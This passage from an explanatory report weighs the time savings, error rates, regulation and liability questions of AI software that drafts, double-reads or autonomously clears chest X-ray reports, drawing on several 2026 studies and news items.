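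The time saved by AI drafts depends on how many need correcting. If writing a report takes 60 seconds, checking a draft takes 40, and correcting it takes another 60, drafting saves time only when fewer than a third of drafts need correcting. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026) covers one large study in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI-written chest X-ray reports and 73.3% of radiologists' own reports. If radiologists had corrected every AI report the reviewers didn't accept, the average report would have taken about 58 seconds at these times, a saving of two seconds. In practice, radiologists might let many of those reports stand, since the reviewers accepted only slightly more of the radiologists' own. Missed findings were also about equally common, at 18.5% for the software and 17.8% for the radiologists.

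ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) describes a study in which 88.4% of AI-written reports were acceptable, similar to the share of radiologists' reports. But the AI-written reports needed revision more often, and most of the chest radiologists surveyed did not think them reliable enough to replace their own.

The newest figures come from Aidoc, which makes the report-drafting product First Read. In a preliminary study of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, independent radiologists reviewed finished reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts. They found discrepancies in 3.3% of chest X-ray reports written with First Read and 4.8% of those written without it (Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026)). This suggests that drafts can improve reports, but the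 figures measure errors, not the time radiologists spend. The product is still investigational. In June 2026 Aidoc announced that the FDA had given it a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up the agency's review but does not permit sales (Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026)).

### Second reading

A hospital can also run the software after the radiologist has finished and recheck the X-rays where the two results differ. This always adds work, but the amount can be small. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, the software's results differed from the reports for 5,289 of 25,104 X-rays from two hospitals. An outside radiologist reviewed all of these in under five hours, at about three seconds each, and found 47 with important findings missing from the reports, or about one for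 every six minutes of extra work. At the same pace, the extra review for 10,000 X-rays would take about two hours.

Three seconds is enough to review a disagreement only when the software's mistake is obvious. In the English trial, the software's result differed from the report on 30.3% of X-rays, and local experts reviewed 26,505 of these. That would take 22 hours at three seconds each, but 442 hours at a minute each, which is more than a quarter of the time needed to read all the trial's X-rays once. The reviewers recommended some action in 4,994 cases, mostly by the family doctor. The paper's summary gives 6,750, which seems to include 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed. The researchers have not yet established how many of the 4,994 cases involved something the original reader had missed, since the software also missed things that the reader had reported.

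Reporting staff in the trial said they could dismiss most false alarms quickly. But Curtis Langlotz, a former president of the Radiological Society of North America, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down, because they have to work out which of its findings are real. Of the 34 users of such software who answered a question about it in *Impact of lung cancer screening on the workload of radiology professionals*, a survey about CT screening, 17 said AI had not changed their workload and 11 said it had reduced it.

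### Who answers for an unread X-ray

Hospitals in the United Kingdom cannot yet let software clear X-rays alone because, as Nash and colleagues explain, the country's rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign off every report. The rules also treat a report as an evaluation of what the image means for the patient. A lifelong smoker who is coughing and losing weight may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal, and software that analyses only the image would have no basis for recommending one. Under data protection law, patients may also be able to refuse a decision made entirely by a machine, so hospitals would have to keep staff available to read their X-rays.

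In the European Union, the Lithuanian company Oxipit holds the first CE mark for software that reports normal chest X-rays without a human. Oxipit says that Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has adopted the product, ChestLink.

No settled rule determines who is liable when such software misses a tumour. Under the instructions for most radiology software, the professional who uses it is responsible for every decision, which makes little sense if no professional saw the image. Nash and colleagues, who expect court cases to settle part of the question, report that some people would hold the manufacturer responsible and others the hospital that installed the software. If hospitals respond by having a radiologist countersign each cleared image, the radiologist has to look at it, and most of the saving in work disappears.

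Checking the software's work also takes time. If radiologists reread 3,000 cleared X-rays and find no missed abnormality, the hospital can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.1%. At a minute per X-ray, rereading them takes 50 hours, the same time that clearing them was supposed to save. A hospital that clears 8.5% of its X-rays, as in Denmark, would need about 35,000 X-rays to collect 3,000 cleared ones. After that it could check a small random sample, but it would have to start again whenever a software update or a new machine might have changed the results.

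The images left for the radiologist would be harder on average. Nash and colleagues warn that reading only abnormal X-rays all day could be more tiring and lead to more mistakes, and that radiologists who rarely see a normal chest may become less sure of recognising one. Trainees also need normal images to learn from. The researchers suggest mixing some cleared X-rays back into the list, which would again reduce the work saved.

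Opinion is divided on whether a doctor is needed. In a debate that RSNA reported in February 2026, the radiologist Saurabh Jha argued that reading chest X-rays no longer requires a medical degree and that AI can do it alone. Of those who responded, 31.6% agreed. At a European congress in March, Gleeson warned that harm could follow if other people used AI to read X-rays without national training, examination or audit (AuntMinnieEurope, 2026). Patients seem cautious too. In a survey cited by Nash and colleagues, 80% of respondents supported the use of AI in radiology but only 5% supported letting it work alone.

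COVID-19 screening would make the question of responsibility more pressing. The networks that Azeem and colleagues reviewed score an X-ray for COVID-19, and a low score does not mean the chest is normal. A person with no infection but an early lung tumour visible on the X-ray could get a negative result and go home. To prevent this, the town would have to add software that checks for other diseases or have a radiologist read every X-ray. Having a radiologist read them all would increase the reading time from 46 hours to 167.
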